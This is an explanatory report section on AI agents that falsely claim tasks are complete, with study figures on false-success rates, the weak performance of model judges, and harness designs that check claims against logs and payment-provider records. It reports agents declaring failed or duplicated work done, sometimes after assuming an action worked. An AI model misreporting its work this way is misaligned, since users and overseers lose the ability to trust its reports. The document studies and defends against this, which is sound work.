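Checking outcomes helped most when a tool had done only part of the work but reported all of it as done. In 27 pairs of this kind, checking raised the share of correct final claims by 52 percentage points (interval 26 to 78).

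### Final reports

Agents often give a more favorable report than the facts support. In 90% of LIMBO's episodes with a duplicate, the agent declared the task completed. In most of those cases, it had produced every required effect before adding one too many. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined the opposite problem, in which an agent claims success but the required change is missing or wrong.

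Advani analysed 9,876 runs of simulated customer-service tasks by eight model families. In two areas, airlines and retail, 45% to 48% of failed runs ended with a false claim of success. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned in writing that an action must have worked instead of checking. In AppWorld, a coding agent recorded success in 76% of the failed runs where it explicitly recorded either success or failure. These runs came from older models than LIMBO's.

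In a third area of customer service, telecoms, only 3% of failures included a false claim. The simulated customer there could also check and change the system, which may have exposed false claims before the conversation ended. But only one area worked this way, so other differences could explain the low rate.

Asking another model to read the transcript is a poor safeguard. Advani tried five models as judges with several kinds of instructions. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, even though some had the full task specification. The judges tended to rate a run as successful when its closing message was confident. When each method could flag 10% of runs for review, a simple statistical classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms,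 and Advani recommends checking the outside system directly where the stakes are high.

A harness with a complete log can automate part of the check on an agent's claim that a task is completed. It needs a list of the effects the task requires. The agent may report the task as completed only if every required effect is confirmed and no attempt to produce one remains unresolved. Otherwise the harness changes the status to "unresolved" and attaches the relevant log entries.

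Suppose the original charge timed out, the agent found no record of it, and a second charge succeeded. The log would contain one attempt with an unknown outcome and one confirmed success, so the harness would reject "completed" and report that the customer may have paid twice. An employee could then check before the customer complained. But if the network had delivered a single charge request twice, the log would contain one request and one success, and the harness would accept the false report of "completed".

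The rule itself takes little compute, but someone has to write down the required effects in a form that a program can read. Checks that use a model take more compute. In a small trial by Creadore, a layer that added planning, verification and recovery to an agent used 37% more input tokens and 51% more output tokens. The agent passed 17 of 36 attempts at command-line tasks both with and without the layer. These tasks did not involve lost replies, so the trial does not show whether such a layer helps after a timeout.

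### Why a perfect log is not a record of the world

A harness can log every request it sends and every reply it receives, never lose an entry, and still leave no way to determine from the log alone how much a customer has paid. If the network delivers a $1,200 charge twice and only one confirmation comes back, the customer has paid $2,400, but the log is identical to the one produced when the charge is delivered once and the customer has paid $1,200.

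A log of attempts also leaves out everything that other people and programs do. An accountant may refund the charge, the customer may pay the same invoice by bank transfer, or a second agent with its own harness may charge the card. None of these events passes through the first harness, so its information about the invoice becomes wrong even though its log still includes every attempt it made.

Even an accurate log of an action can mislead an agent about whether its task is done. In one set of runs by Pakhomov and colleagues, agents declared 1,074 tasks done. In 393 of these (37%), the agent had saved a wrong value and received an accurate confirmation that the system had saved it.

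Zhang describes a similar limit of Agent libOS. A full set of records shows that the runtime followed its procedure, but it doesn't prove that the provider did what it reported. An administrator with database access could also alter the records.

The harness has to compare its log with the payment provider's records, and should do so in both directions. For each unresolved charge in the log, it can search the provider's records by key or invoice number and replace "unknown" with a dated result. It can also check the provider's list for charges that match no log entry, or two charges that match the same one. Only this second search will find a duplicate that the network created, because the log contains no sign of it.
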